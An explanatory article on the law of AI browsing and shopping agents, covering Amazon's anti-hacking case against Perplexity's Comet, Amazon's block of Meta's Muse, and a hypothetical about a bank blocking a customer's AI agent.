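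On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that, under this decision, a website can withdraw a company's access even if users willingly shared their passwords with it, and a company that continues after a formal letter telling it to stop breaks the anti-hacking law. On that reasoning, Amazon's letter ended any rights Perplexity had through its users. The Ninth Circuit paused the injunction before it took effect.

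On 4 August the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside, holding that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. The judges therefore did not have to decide whose permission counted. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person. The judges considered the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so in their view the user had accessed Amazon.

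Power Ventures was different because that company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could criminalise ordinary people who use an AI browser, and applied the rule that courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak because it was largely a claim that the assistant might not pick the best price or product.

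The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had joined Mozilla and three other organisations in a brief supporting Perplexity, welcomed the result as legally and technically correct. Kieran McCarthy, a lawyer who had criticised Chesney's decision, agreed but noted that the judges had left the Power Ventures precedent in place (McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). A company that accesses a website from its own servers after receiving a letter like Amazon's may still be breaking the law.

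Amazon asked for a larger panel to rehear the case, but the court refused on 10 September, with no judge calling for a vote. Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). On 1 December, Eslinger (2026) reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that a California federal judge had dismissed part of the new complaint but let the claims about Comet on iPhones and iPads go ahead. Those claims could succeed where the earlier ones failed if the mobile version connects Perplexity's own servers to Amazon's.

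### Amazon's block on Muse

Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's shop from Muse, Meta's AI agent, and Meta declined. On the evening of 20 September, without waiting for the courts, Amazon began showing a notice to people who had sent Muse to shop on its site. The notice said that an unauthorised AI agent was violating the Conditions of Use they had accepted.

Amazon said it blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, because Meta never told Amazon that Muse would visit the shop, Muse doesn't identify itself, and it "appears to capture and store customer credentials" (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Amazon has published no evidence for the last claim. Meta had already said that it keeps each user's credentials in that user's own virtual machine, where the model works only with stand-ins for them. Search Engine Journal found no independent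 check of Meta's account.

An Amazon spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, and said such apps should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison works if Meta is offering its own service on top of Amazon's, but less well if Muse is closer to a customer's assistant, because a restaurant that refuses a delivery company would still hand a meal to the nephew a customer sends to collect it. Amazon also has a competing service, Alexa for Shopping, which came out in May, and another tool, Buy for Me, which shops on other companies' sites. Amazon says Buy for Me identifies itself and lets brands opt out, which is what it is asking of Meta.

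### What the Ninth Circuit left open

The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Their decision concerns how one word in two anti-hacking statutes applies to one browser.

They left contract law alone, and a footnote says that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Such terms can be enforced. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that hiQ, a company that copied LinkedIn profiles, won an important ruling under the anti-hacking law but still paid $500,000 and accepted a permanent injunction after a judge found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. Amazon's position against Meta is harder, because the Conditions of Use on its notice bind the shopper rather than Meta. Amazon could sue its own customers, which would be unpopular, or try other claims against Meta, such as unfair competition or interference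 with its computers.

Eric Goldman, a law professor who runs the blog that published McCarthy's post, thinks that if websites can enforce any barrier they put in their terms, people will risk liability just by browsing without reading the terms. But he also thinks operators need some legal power to exclude visitors, if only to fend off attacks.

The court lifted an order against Perplexity, but its decision does not require Amazon to serve Comet or Muse. Amazon is still free to detect and block them. Perplexity had declined to label its assistant in a way that would have made this easy.

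The judges also left room for a different result if an AI company has more control over its software. Muse runs on a computer in Meta's cloud, so its requests to Amazon don't pass through the shopper's machine as Comet's do. That makes Muse look more like Power Ventures, especially now that Amazon has asked Meta to stop. The same reasoning might help a bank that has told a provider to stay out of its customers' accounts. A law that treats Muse and Comet differently because of where the browser runs would seem odd to a user who gives both the same instruction.

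### Mrs Ortiz's blocked transfer

Suppose Mrs Ortiz's AI agent has behaved perfectly. It has found an insured account in her own name that pays 5%, and kept back enough money for her bills. But her bank detects the agent and blocks it.

A customer whose bank shuts out her AI agent probably has no remedy in the United States. In many states, a bank that refused a relative's notarised power of attorney without a valid ground could face a court order and have to pay legal costs, but no comparable statute protects software. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act does make a bank liable for failing to carry out a transfer that its customer properly ordered, but the transfer has to fit the terms of her account, which may require her to log in herself. Amazon v. Perplexity doesn't help her either, because it limits what a website can do to an AI company under the anti-hacking laws and gives the user no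 right to access the site.

Her case would be better if the bank's terms said nothing about automated tools. Under the ruling, software is only the user's tool, so the order would be hers, and a bank generally has to carry out its customer's valid orders. An English bank would owe her that duty too unless a term excused it, and the term would have to be fair to her as a consumer. But winning would be worth little if she could easily have made the transfer herself, because a court would expect her to have done so. A week's lost interest on the $18,000 comes to $17 at most.

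A missed bill could cost her much more. If the block stopped the software from renewing her home insurance and nobody told her, she might find out only after a fire. The bank would still rely on its terms, but she could argue that it knew payments were failing and should have warned her. Her argument would be stronger if the bank had let the software pay her bills for months and then stopped it without notice.

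For now she would do better to use the access her bank still permits. With a read-only connection, the software can find the better account and tell her how much to move, and she can make the transfer herself. She could also ask her nephew to make it under his power of attorney, or switch to a bank that accepts orders from AI agents through a protocol, as Mercury does.
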